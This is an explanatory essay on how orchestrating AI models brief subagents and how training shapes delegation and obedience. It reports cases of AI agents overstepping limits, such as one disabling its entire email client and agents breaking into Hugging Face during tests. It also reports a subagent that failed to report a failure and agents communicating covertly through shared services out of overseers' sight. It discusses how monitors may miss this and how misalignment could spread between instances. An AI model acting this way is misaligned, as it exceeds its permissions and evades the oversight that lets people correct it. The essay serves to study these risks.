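# How objectives pass from orchestrating AI models to their subagents

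## What are orchestrators and subagents, and what passes between them?

In many AI systems, one running copy of a language model, the *orchestrator*, receives a request, divides it into parts and writes instructions for other running copies, the *subagents*. The subagents carry out the parts and report back, and the orchestrator combines their reports into an answer. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor support this arrangement, as Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *MS-Eval*, a benchmark of how well models delegate. Anthropic's Research feature also uses this arrangement, with a lead agent that plans a search and launches several subagents to run it in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), who consulted companies for *Risks and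 controls for multi-agent systems*, found in mid-2026 that few organisations outside software development were deliberately connecting agents to one another.

A subagent usually reads what the orchestrator wrote about one part of the person's request, not the request itself. The orchestrator therefore has to preserve what the person wanted when it rewrites the request.

### Instances and contexts

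A company that offers a language model runs many copies of it at once, each called a *model instance*. Instances of the same model have had identical training, so they share general knowledge and tendencies, but none has access to what the others are doing. An instance gets its information about the current job from its *context*, which is the text it can read while it works, including its instructions, the results of any tools it uses and its own earlier output.

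An instance becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a file editor, observes the outcome, and then repeats these steps. Each outcome goes into the context, so the context grows with every turn.

That growth is the main reason builders split work up. A context has a maximum size (128,000 tokens, or word fragments, for each agent in the tests by Ding and colleagues), and a model that has read many pages of search results tends to make worse decisions, sometimes well before its context is full. If a subagent reads forty files and returns one page, only that page enters the orchestrator's context. Splitting also saves time, since independent parts can run in parallel. It also allows subagents to specialize. One that reviews documents, for example, can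 have its own detailed instructions and no ability to edit anything. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* counts the missing background as another advantage, because a reviewer that starts without a project's history does not inherit the assumptions and blind spots that built up in it.

The benefits of delegating to subagents are less clear than the practice's popularity suggests. Ding and colleagues took 166 workplace tasks and judged that 89 called for subagents, while a single agent could handle the other 77 efficiently enough. They then ran eight models with and without delegation. Delegation generally raised costs. It made most of the open-source models more successful and faster, but the closed-source ones, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse on both counts. The benefit depended on whether the orchestrator delegated the right things, and unnecessary or redundant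 delegation only added overhead.

### One delegation from start to finish

Suppose the manager of a small charity types this to an AI assistant: "Find a venue for our staff training day on 14 May, for forty people and under £1,500. Don't contact any venues yet, because the trustees haven't approved the date." Earlier in the conversation, the manager had mentioned that two of the staff use wheelchairs.

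The orchestrator has all of this in its context. It lists six possible venues and divides the remaining work among three subagents, one each for venues, catering and travel. It writes to the venues subagent: "Establish which of these six venues are free on 14 May and what each charges for forty people. Return a table." This is the *brief*, the text in which an orchestrator tells a subagent what to do.

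What else a subagent sees depends on the product. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code subagent normally starts with a fresh context that contains none of the earlier conversation. It gets a system prompt (standing instructions that define its role), descriptions of its tools and, in most cases, the project's instruction file if there is one. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build on the same software, describes the brief as the only content the orchestrator passes to its subagent. It advises putting any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent needs directly into the brief. The venue subagent therefore has no information about the trustees. It would have been told about them, or about the wheelchairs, only if the orchestrator had included them in the brief.

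The subagent works alone. It opens six websites and finds prices and a booking calendar on two of them, but only an enquiry form on the other four. When it finishes, its final message goes back to the orchestrator, while its searches, dead ends and reasoning stay in its own context. Claude Code saves a transcript that a person can open later, but does not add it to the orchestrator's context. The message arrives under a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside it carry no authority from the user.

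Finally, the orchestrator merges the three reports and writes to the manager, often condensing them again as it does so. The normal division of knowledge looks like this:

| | Orchestrator | Venue subagent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The manager's request and the earlier conversation | Sees it | Does not see it |
| The orchestrator's plan and reasoning | Sees it | Does not see it |
| The brief | Wrote it | Sees it |
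| The venue subagent's searches and reasoning | Does not see them | Sees them |
| The venue subagent's final report | Sees it | Wrote it |
| The catering and travel subagents' work | Sees their final reports | Does not see it |

These defaults have exceptions. The biggest in Claude Code is the *fork*, a subagent that starts with a copy of the entire conversation, and the orchestrator can now launch forks without being asked. A fork would have read the manager's instruction about contacting venues. An orchestrator can also send corrections to an ordinary subagent during its run, which Anthropic says the subagent treats as normal direction of its task. Some subagents can message other agents by name. Still, isolated subagents are standard well beyond Claude Code. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) observed that agents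 working under an orchestrator generally have no view of the full task. When the orchestrator divides the work badly, the mistake affects every agent below it, and none of them is well placed to notice.

A subagent can also brief further agents of its own, which is called *sub-delegation*. The venue subagent might start one agent for each of the six venues, and write each agent's brief based on its own. Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation by default, with up to 20 running at once. It doesn't limit how many an orchestrator can start over a session. Anthropic warns developers that one prompt can produce a tree of agents, and offers a spending cap alongside the limits on depth and number.

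### Hierarchies, peer groups and pipelines

Some multi-agent systems have no orchestrator, and the agents work as peers. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes one version in which agents read from and write to a shared store, so each can use the others' findings as they appear. Reid and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, the collaborative swarm, whose members share one high-level goal and decide together how to divide it. Peers can duplicate each other's work or keep working without making progress, but they do not depend on one agent's summary of the job.

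Anthropic calls the orchestrator in a hierarchy an information bottleneck. Suppose one subagent is choosing a caterer and another is choosing a venue. If the catering subagent learns that one venue requires its own expensive caterer, the venue subagent finds out only if the orchestrator notices the connection and passes the information on. Important details often disappear after several such handoffs.

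In a fixed pipeline, a developer sets the steps in advance. A customer-service system, for example, might use one model to sort incoming questions and send each to a specialist model. Reid and colleagues found that companies running such systems typically pass on the whole original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Larger pipelines can coordinate hundreds of agents from a script that runs outside any model's context. A pipeline's designer decides beforehand what each stage is for and can test it. The practical difference in a hierarchy is that the orchestrator writes objectives during the run, in response to a request nobody had seen before, and passes them directly to other agents.

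Real systems mix these designs, and a hierarchy may contain a shared store or a pipeline as one of its parts.

### Intent, objectives and working goals

The charity's request contains several different things that everyday speech would lump together as "the goal".

*Intent* is what the original requester wants, including limits they didn't state. The manager wants an affordable room for forty and doesn't want anyone to contact the venues yet. The manager also wants a room that all the staff can get into and would surely object to a provisional booking in the charity's name, but didn't mention either in the request.

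An *intermediate objective* is a task the orchestrator sets because it helps fulfil the larger request. In this example, it is to find out which of six venues are free on 14 May. The manager never asked for this, and it is useful only as a step toward what the manager did ask for.

A *working goal* is the outcome that a subagent's behaviour actually aims at during its run. The brief alone doesn't show this, because the subagent may pursue something slightly different, such as a table with no empty cells. The evidence is what it does when the task gets difficult. For example, when four of the six venues publish no calendar, the subagent could leave those rows blank, invent plausible entries, or fill in the enquiry forms.

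Suppose the subagent fills in the forms. Four venues reply and the table is complete, so the subagent has followed its brief exactly, but it has also done the one thing the manager ruled out. It has high *fidelity to the brief*, which is how closely a subagent follows its brief, but low *fidelity to the intent*, which is how well its work serves what the original requester wanted. A subagent that left the four rows blank would have scored low on the first measure and high on the second. One that invented the entries would have failed on both.

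In the first case, the orchestrator made the mistake. It had the manager's instruction in its context but left it out of the brief. The subagent's work matched that brief, so checking one against the other would not have revealed the mistake, and a more obedient subagent would not have helped.

### Goals that belong to a context

The venue subagent treats 14 May as part of its goal only because its brief mentions the date. The same model with a different brief would not have that goal. This is a *context-bound goal*, which a model instance has only because of what is in its current context. A *cross-context goal* is one that a model pursues in many unrelated contexts because of its training. If training had left a model with a drive to score well with whoever grades it, that drive would show up in venue searches, code reviews and medical questions alike. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures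 to memetic spread of misaligned values* makes much the same distinction between AIs that might scheme against their developers only in certain contexts and AIs that might do so coherently across all contexts.

A third property is a goal's *reach*, which is how many instances, resources and hours of work go toward it. Four instances work on the charity's request for a few minutes, or ten if the venue subagent delegates further. Reach is separate from whether a goal is context-bound or cross-context. A goal that exists only because of one conversation can have a great deal of reach if the orchestrator has many subagents.

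The distinction matters because many arguments for AI catastrophe assume a model that pursues the same goal everywhere. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed objective, one concerned only with outcomes, tends to bring about disaster. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that many catastrophe scenarios assume a single optimizer with one overriding goal, whereas intelligent agents pursue different and even conflicting aims as their situation changes. If that is right, a bad goal may appear in only one context, but it stays contained only if it cannot spread. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that it can spread, for instance through codebases that many instances share, and considers this the most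 plausible near-term route to an AI that is consistently hostile to its developers' aims, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* points out that one misaligned model could be enough if its outputs influence the others. Delegation is another possible channel, since orchestrators routinely pass objectives to other instances. If a harmful objective can spread this way, catastrophe may not require a model that holds the same goal in every context.

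## How does an orchestrator's intermediate objective become a subagent's goal?

An orchestrator turns an intermediate objective into a subagent's goal by writing it down and passing it to the subagent as an assignment. Even if the wording is identical, the two instances may act differently when something goes wrong, because only the orchestrator's context contains the plan that the objective belongs to and the reason for it.

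### From plan to assignment

The orchestrator starts by planning. For the charity's training day, it might reason that it can't recommend a venue without knowing which ones are free and what they cost, so it should find that out for a shortlist of six. The manager's overall aim, *G*, is to find a suitable, affordable room on 14 May without anyone contacting the venues yet. The intermediate objective, *g*, is to produce a table showing which of the six are free and at what price. The orchestrator assumes that the charity could use these six venues; call this assumption *A*. It picks *g* only because it expects that, if *A* is true, achieving *g* will help to achieve *G*.

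The orchestrator then writes the brief, which can leave out the reason for the objective. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts of a working system in which an orchestrator creates a new subagent for each step. To delegate, the orchestrator fills in a structured message with fields for its reasoning, the task instruction, the relevant findings so far, the choice of model and, in some versions, the tools. The subagent's prompt has slots for the instruction, under the heading "Your Task", and for the findings, but not for the reasoning. The subagent therefore doesn't see the orchestrator's explanation of why g matters unless the orchestrator repeats it in the instruction or the findings.

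The orchestrator briefs its subagent in ordinary prose, and no software checks that the brief conveys what the orchestrator meant. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for building personal AI agents, describes the link between the two as "fundamentally a prompt", which the subagent interprets according to its own role and context. According to the paper, this makes delegation flexible but also risky, because a correct specification depends on how well the orchestrator writes.

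Builders try to compensate with rules, such as the instruction Ding and colleagues gave the orchestrator in their benchmark to make every subagent prompt self-contained. That helps, but a self-contained prompt can include everything needed to carry out g (six names, a date, a headcount) without explaining why anyone wants g. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an essay on using subagents in software work, points out that only the orchestrator builds up an understanding over a long session and remembers why it made a particular design decision. Even the orchestrator can lose information, because many systems compress a long conversation into a summary to save space. Zhu and colleagues warn that if the summary omits a constraint the user stated early on, later reasoning builds on the mistake with no sign that anything is wrong.

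### The four parts of a subagent

Ruan and colleagues describe any agent as having four parts: instruction, context, tools and model (I, C, T, M). Their orchestrator chooses all four each time it delegates. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for writing machine-checked proofs in which the orchestrator makes almost the same choices, setting each subagent's role, instructions, background notes, files and model. Each part affects the subagent's working goal differently.

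The orchestrator's instruction states the objective and what counts as success. The success criterion matters as much as the objective because it determines when the subagent can stop. "Return a table" and "tell me which venues look promising" require much the same research, but asking for a table makes an empty cell look like a failure.

Context, in this narrower sense, is the background that the orchestrator selects for the subagent. Ruan and colleagues varied only this part on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants. The system answered 86% correctly when subagents received only an instruction, 84% when they inherited everything the orchestrator had, and 96% when the orchestrator picked out the relevant history. The first two results differ by one question, which means little. The gain of five or six questions from selecting the history is more suggestive,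 though still small. Ruan and colleagues attribute it to clues from earlier steps, which were missing from the bare instruction and hard to find in the full history.

A subagent's tools limit how it can pursue g. If the venue subagent can read web pages but not submit forms, it can't send an enquiry, however it interprets its brief. In Anthropic's developer kit, a tool that the developer leaves off a subagent's list is absent from its session, and the subagent works without it, with no error message or request for permission. Removing a tool doesn't necessarily make the outcome milder. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies of AI agents, describes an agent that had no tool for deleting emails. To fulfil what it treated as a duty to protect confidential information, the agent disabled its entire email client, without reliably checking that the information was gone.

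A subagent's underlying model supplies both its skill and its habits. Ruan and colleagues built a system that always used Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator. It answered 80% of GAIA's 165 questions when the subagents also ran on Gemini 3 Flash, 68% when they ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and 61% when they ran on Claude 4.5 Haiku. The same orchestrator therefore got quite different results depending on which model received its briefs, but the scores don't show whether the subagents that failed were pursuing the right objective or an easier one.

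### From means to end

Moving g from one context to another can change its status. For the orchestrator, g is a means. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains that the value of a means depends on the future it is expected to bring about, while an end has value whatever happens later. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* notes that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. But a friend told only "please drive to the supermarket" would still go, and would have done exactly what was asked.

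Theorists of rational agents worked out a precise version of this difference decades ago. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, characterised a commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, summarise two of the resulting types. An agent with a "fanatical" commitment keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is unachievable. An agent with a *relativized* commitment may also drop the goal when it believes that some other specified condition holds. Applied to delegation, the stopping rules are:

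- With g alone, stop when g is achieved or looks impossible.
- With g, G and A, stop when g is achieved or looks impossible, when A turns out to be false, or when nobody wants G any longer.

A subagent with the second rule can work just as hard, but it has more reasons to stop. A subagent that has only g cannot act on those reasons because it doesn't know what to check.

Losing G also removes limits on how the subagent pursues g. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, imagine someone who wants to bake a chocolate cake but has run out of cocoa. This person wants cocoa as a means to the cake, so they will take care not to smash the eggs or wreck the oven while fetching it, since the cake needs those too. Similarly, in a restaurant with several chefs, a chef who cares about the restaurant's success will leave the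 remaining eggs where the others can find them and avoid using up the clean plates. Wentworth and Lorell argue that pursuing something as a means already includes this considerate behaviour.

This requires the chef to know about the restaurant, however. Someone sent out for cocoa who has never heard of the cake has no reason to protect the eggs. An orchestrator that passes on g without G therefore removes what was supposed to make intermediate objectives safe. Even when the subagent knows G, the protection is only partial. Wentworth and Lorell note that a chef devoted to the restaurant might still be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city, because the restaurant doesn't depend on that driver.

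Yudkowsky calls the replacement of a larger goal by one of its own subgoals *subgoal stomp*. LessWrong's *Subgoal Stomp* says this can happen through a bug, when an AI starts with the right goal and its goals then shift. It can also happen when a designer gives the AI, as its highest goal, what was only one of the designer's subgoals. Delegation looks much more like the designer's error. The orchestrator doesn't have to malfunction, and it may have G in its context the whole time. The entry compares the designer's error to that of a manager who pays her staff a bonus for each bug they find and fix. The staff make sure there are plenty of easy bugs, which correctly pursues the goal she gave them but harms the quality of the software.

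The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because language models rarely take a brief this literally. A model whose brief mentions forty people and a date in May will probably infer that someone is organising an event, and it can draw on general knowledge of what organisers care about. So the change from means to end is a matter of degree. But the model bases its guess about G on what people usually want, so the guess is least reliable where this requester wants something unusual.

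### When the assumption turns out false

Suppose two of the staff use wheelchairs, so the orchestrator took its six venues from a directory that lists them all as having step-free access. The directory is out of date. At four of the six, the training room is up a flight of stairs, as the venues' own websites show.

A subagent that has only g opens the websites and collects dates and prices. It may well read about the stairs, but its brief gives it no reason to record them. It returns an accurate, complete table. The orchestrator never learns about the stairs, so it recommends the cheapest room, which two people cannot get into. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of how AI systems act on people's behalf, uses the term *agency loss* for cases like this, in which the agent completes its local task but damages the user's broader purpose, partly because of the terms of the delegation.

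Suppose the brief had two more sentences: "The room is for a staff training day, and two of the forty people use wheelchairs. I chose these six because a directory lists them as step-free." The same web page now contradicts the step-free listing mentioned in the brief. The subagent can report the problem, skip the prices for the four unusable rooms and check the other two more carefully.

With only A, the subagent could report that the directory was wrong, but it couldn't tell whether stairs ruled a venue out or were a minor drawback. With only G, it would probably check access itself, but it wouldn't know that the orchestrator was relying on the directory, which could matter a good deal if the catering and travel subagents were using it too.

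Ruan and colleagues report a real case of a false assumption in a brief. The orchestrator had to find out how many of twelve zodiac figures in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art had a visible hand. In its first brief, it suggested some catalogue numbers from memory, which belonged to unrelated works. The subagent reported this, and in the second brief the orchestrator told the next subagent not to use those numbers. It still guessed that the figures were from the Tang dynasty, but by the third brief it was describing a jade set from the Qing. It reached the right answer, eleven, after ten attempts and about $3 of computing. These subagents had an advantage over the venue subagent because the system's prompt for these questions also includes the original question, labelled "for reference", while telling each subagent to concentrate on its own task. A subagent with only the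 catalogue numbers might have counted hands on the wrong objects.

Recovery also depends on whether the subagent reports problems and whether the orchestrator believes it. Giving a subagent A is of little use if the orchestrator dismisses a report that A is false. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search systems, describes a subagent that couldn't open a web page because the site barred robots. It didn't report the failure, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. In another case, a subagent correctly reported that a novel came out in 2016, but the orchestrator decided from its own memory that the year was 2022 and concluded that the subagent was wrong.

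Developers who use LangChain's agent software can pass on everything with a single setting, which, according to LangChain's documentation, turns an isolated subagent into a fork. The 84% score for full inheritance is one reason to hesitate before always doing so. Subagents that know G may also take more initiative than anyone wants. For example, the venue subagent might replace the four unsuitable venues with others across town while the travel subagent is still working out routes to the original six. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) anticipated this problem in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, pointing out that a helper can wreck a shared plan or waste effort if it changes its part without reconsidering the whole. A good brief therefore also needs to tell the subagent when to report a failed assumption and when to act on it.

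Some systems take a middle approach. The proof-writing system can attach notes to a brief, including a list of statements known to be false, with a counterexample for each. This passes on what the orchestrator has learned about its assumptions without the rest of its history. *ScopeAct* (2026), a system that operates mobile phones, keeps G with the planner. The planner divides the user's instruction into subgoals, and a second model chooses the taps and swipes for each one, using only the subgoal and a record of its own actions. The second model hands control back if it reaches twelve actions. When the planned subgoals run out, the planner compares the state of the phone with the user's original instruction and adds subgoals for anything missing. This check catches omissions well enough, but it is less suited to irreversible actions. An enquiry form, for example, would already have been sent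 by the time of the review.

### What competes with the brief

The brief is only one of several influences on a subagent's working goal. A subagent usually also has a system prompt, which a developer may have written months earlier for every job of that kind. Zhu and colleagues point out that an orchestrator needs information about a subagent's identity and strengths, but not its internal workings. The brief can therefore conflict with the system prompt without the orchestrator detecting it. For example, the system prompt for the charity's research subagents might include the line "Never return incomplete results", which was probably sensible for the jobs the developer had in mind. But when the brief asks for a table and some venues don't publish their calendars, that line makes the subagent more likely to invent entries or fill in enquiry forms.

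The prompts from Ruan and colleagues contain a mild version of this tension. Each subagent has a limited number of steps, 50 in their experiments. In the prompt for command-line tasks, they warn the subagent that it will lose its work if it runs out of steps before reporting, and in the prompt for research questions, they order it to finish at once when five or fewer steps remain. These instructions are reasonable because the orchestrator can't use unreported work. But they give the subagent a second goal, reporting before its steps run out, which can conflict with the task near the limit.

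A fork has no specialised system prompt because it inherits the orchestrator's. When an orchestrator resumes an old subagent, the new objective competes with the subagent's earlier task instead. Ding and colleagues told their orchestrators to prefer a subagent that already held relevant context, which saves it from repeating work. According to Anthropic, a resumed subagent keeps its full history, including its earlier reasoning. If the venue subagent were resumed to look for hotels, its context would still contain its old brief and conclusions.

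Trained habits also compete with the brief. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* warns that a generic prior, an expectation formed from what people usually want, can override a preference that matters to a particular user. Most people who ask about a venue would welcome an email to confirm the date, but the charity's manager would not. The next section covers how training makes subagents obedient and what developers have published about whose instructions come first.

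Finally, whatever the subagent reads while it works enters the same context as its brief. A venue's website might say "contact us today to hold this price". The subagent should treat that as information about the venue, but it also suggests a next step that fits the assignment. Anthropic's documentation says Claude Code scans each subagent's final message for text that imitates system instructions or mentions permission settings. The scan flags such text and neutralizes any imitation, without removing or rewording what the subagent wrote. This gives the orchestrator some protection, but it happens after the subagent has already read the website.

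### Is "goal" the right word?

One might object that a subagent has no goal and merely executes a task, since it didn't choose g and the assignment ends when it reports. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish three levels of autonomy. An agent with *executive autonomy* carries out a plan that someone else has fully specified. One with *planning autonomy* is given a result to achieve and works out how, and one with *goal autonomy* may find goals of its own. According to the objection, a subagent that follows its brief has planning autonomy at most, so the word "goal" suggests an independence it lacks. Some subagents don't even have planning autonomy. If the brief is "open this page and copy the price in the second column", the word "task" covers everything the subagent does.

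Most briefs are more open than that, and this openness is the reason to delegate to a model instead of a script. An orchestrator specifies a result because it has no information about what the venues' websites look like. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that delegating to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, and that an open delegation hands over the search for a plan along with the task. The subagent has to choose among methods and adjust when one fails. The agent that disabled its email client did both when it lacked the obvious tool and found another way to get roughly the result it was pursuing. Its actions are hard to describe without mentioning that result.

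Their account of helping also covers goals that originate with someone else. In their terms, an agent *adopts* a goal when it has the goal "since and for so long as" another agent has it. Ideally, a subagent would hold its orchestrator's goals this way, but an isolated subagent can't fully do so. If the manager cancels the training day, g immediately becomes pointless, yet the subagent will carry on until it finishes or someone messages or stops it.

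A subagent's behaviour can help show which description fits it. If one venue's website is down, a subagent that is executing steps will report an error, while one that is aiming at a result will look for the same information elsewhere, perhaps on the local council's site. If the first page it opens has reliable dates and prices for all six venues, a subagent aiming at the result should check the page and stop, while one following a procedure will still open the other five websites. If a subagent could easily fill gaps in the table with plausible guesses, its choice to guess or not is evidence of whether it is aiming for the facts or for a table that looks complete.

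Another way to test whether a subagent treats g as a means or an end is to tell it halfway through that four of the venues are inaccessible, or that the manager has cancelled the event. If it drops the work that no longer serves any purpose, it was treating g as a means, but if it understands the news and still carries on filling in the table, it was treating g as an end. If the subagent's brief did not include G or A, this test amounts to supplying them late and seeing whether they make a difference.

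A single action is weak evidence in any of these tests. Rao and Georgeff point out that someone can intend to have a tooth filled, knowing it will hurt, without intending the pain. Likewise, a subagent may email a venue without having contact as a goal. To find out, one would have to see whether it still sends the email when it can check the venue's calendar online.

On this evidence, "goal" is a fair word for what a subagent pursues under an open brief, if it refers to a pattern of behaviour rather than a desire. When an orchestrator names only a result, the subagent looks for the steps itself, so it can take a harmful step that the orchestrator never specified. An orchestrator that dictates every step would have to specify the harmful step first.

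## How does training shape what orchestrators ask and what subagents obey?

A model already has habits when it receives its brief, many of them formed by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks many times, receives a score (the *reward*) for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. People training a hierarchy of models could reward a subagent for doing what its brief says or for helping the original requester get what they wanted, and the two choices teach different kinds of obedience.

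### The feudal rule

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) described a hierarchy of managers that learned to find a goal in a maze. The top manager covered the whole maze, and managers at each lower level covered areas a quarter the size of those one level up. A manager could order the level below to head north, south, east or west, or to search the current area. Only the lowest level moved through the maze. The managers were sets of learned numbers and did not understand language, so an order initially meant nothing to the sub-manager receiving it. The sub-manager learned what the order meant from which responses earned reward.

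Their central rule, *reward hiding*, is that a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out an order whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. Call the order *g* and the manager's task *G*, as in the previous section. A sub-manager that misses *g* gets nothing, even if it happens to bring about *G*. A companion rule, *information hiding*, keeps the sub-manager from knowing *G*.

This lets the lower levels learn their tasks before the upper levels have learned theirs. A sub-manager can become good at crossing its part of the maze while the managers above are still sending it the wrong way, and the skill stays useful if the goal moves. In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower than a standard learner at first because it wasted many moves on impossible orders and on searching in the wrong places. It then improved much faster, and the pattern was similar after Dayan and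 Hinton moved the goal. They did little to tune the learning settings, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) later compared workers rewarded for meeting a manager's subgoals with agents that shared a single reward. The feudal arrangement performed better, especially as the system grew, provided the manager had an adequate set of subgoals to choose from.

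Dayan and Hinton say the rule can be very inefficient, because each sub-manager has to learn to satisfy every order its manager sets, including pointless ones. They also concede that a sub-manager that knew the larger task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. They kept that information hidden anyway, because sub-managers that took the wider view would each face a problem as large as the whole maze.

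In the charity example, the feudal rule would give full reward to the subagent that completed its table by sending enquiry forms and none to one that left four rows blank. Repeated over thousands of tasks, this would train subagents to follow the brief even when that goes against the intent behind it.

### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

Language-model hierarchies don't have to follow the feudal rule, and the best-documented one, in the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot, doesn't. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 relevant works up to May 2026 and found that Kimi was the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code described how those products run agents in parallel, but not whether they had been trained to coordinate through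 reinforcement learning.

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a method that trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of the model from earlier in its training, so carrying out briefs and returning results doesn't change how they behave. For the orchestrator, a subagent's report is an observation about the world, much like a page of search results. To save computing, Moonshot starts the orchestrator with small subagents and moves to larger ones later.

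The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result of the whole task. The other two address specific ways training can go wrong. An orchestrator may settle into doing everything itself, so r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents. It could then earn that reward by starting many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. An orchestrator could presumably raise its finish rate by handing out easy subtasks, too. Moonshot reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result counts.

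Moonshot also limits the time a task can take, measured in a way that favours delegation. For each stage, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, which then take 5, 8 and 20 steps, the stage counts as 21 steps instead of 34. The orchestrator could lower that count by splitting up the 20-step job, but not by splitting the shorter ones. The training prompts don't include instructions to delegate, but the tasks are hard to finish in time without delegating. On broad searches, the resulting system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

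This reward does not score briefs directly. If leaving out the date of the training day would ruin the final result, the orchestrator will learn to include it. It has no comparable reason to pass on "don't contact any venues yet" unless some training tasks include such limits and the final score penalizes breaking them. The tasks Moonshot describes include searches, analysis of long documents and downloading large numbers of files, which mostly seem to reward finding or finishing things. An orchestrator trained on them could become very good at telling a subagent what it needs for the task but remain unreliable at passing on what the requester wanted to avoid. This is an inference from the reward, and Moonshot did not measure it.

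Limits on time may also affect briefs. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out that training agents to work together under tight limits on words and turns pushes them toward terse messages, which people may find harder to interpret and monitor.

### Who gets the blame for a bad result

When a hierarchy fails, the orchestrator may have written a bad brief or a subagent may have carried out a good one badly. Working out which happened is a version of the *credit assignment* problem. The final score isn't enough to tell because, as the Kimi team note, a correct answer can hide a subagent's mistakes, and a wrong one doesn't mean that every subagent erred.

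Freezing the subagents avoids the question of how to divide credit and blame, because all of it goes to the orchestrator. If a subagent misreads a clear brief, training still penalizes the orchestrator for writing it. Over many attempts, this should teach the orchestrator to write briefs that suit the subagents it has, including their weaknesses. That is useful, but it may not carry over to a different subagent. Ruan and colleagues found that one orchestrator did much better with some subagent models than with others, which suggests that the match between the two matters.

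Dayan and Hinton handled part of this problem more directly. In their system, a manager revised its estimate of an order's value only when the levels below had carried the order out, so the estimate didn't fall merely because a sub-manager had failed to follow it. A program can check whether an agent in a maze went south, but checking whether a subagent followed a paragraph of prose instructions is much harder.

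One could also estimate a brief's value by asking how the result would have changed if the orchestrator had written a different brief and everything else had stayed the same. Zhang found only one method among the 84 works that explicitly estimates the value of individual messages this way. Most methods assign credit to whole agents or roles. Zhang found no method for training the decision to stop, which matters when an orchestrator keeps sending out briefs after the work is no longer useful. Meanwhile, by Moonshot's figures, the limit rose from 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps in K2.5 to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps in its successor, K2.6.

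Some researchers instead train the subagent and freeze the main agent, an approach that *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) surveys. In one example, a search subagent collects documents, a frozen model answers a question from them, and the subagent earns reward only if the answer is correct. This reverses the feudal rule, because the reward depends on G. A subagent that returns a tidy set of documents earns nothing if they lack the fact needed to answer the question. But the method needs a measure of success that covers everything the requester cares about. For the charity, someone would have had to specify in advance that contacting a venue counts as a failure.

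Dividing credit more finely could also create new problems. Anderson warns that if trainers reward each agent for how much it seems to have contributed, agents will have an incentive to free-ride, exaggerate their part, or obscure their work so that others can't take credit for it.

### OpenAI's collaboration training

OpenAI disclosed more about its own training in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company trains its frontier models to communicate with one another when they have a specific collaboration tool. A model with this tool can decide to launch a few subagents, delegate tasks to them and exchange information with them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account, adds that these features are on in only a fraction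 of samples. In most training and testing, the agents are supposed to be isolated.

When OpenAI reviewed its models' written reasoning, it found rare cases in training where agents without the tool had communicated anyway. Typically, one agent left a note or file on a shared service, often as a memory aid. Another agent found it, inferred that other agents were present, and began using the service to reach them. OpenAI gives an invented but representative example in which an agent writes its answer to question 12 into a web address and, in the same address, asks for the answer to question 19.

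OpenAI then measured the rate of unauthorised communication during one of the training runs behind the model that drove the attack. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The chart of serious cases uses an expanded scale, so they may still have been a small share of the total. The figures also rely on AI monitors that read the models' reasoning, and these could have missed exchanges that the reasoning didn't make obvious.

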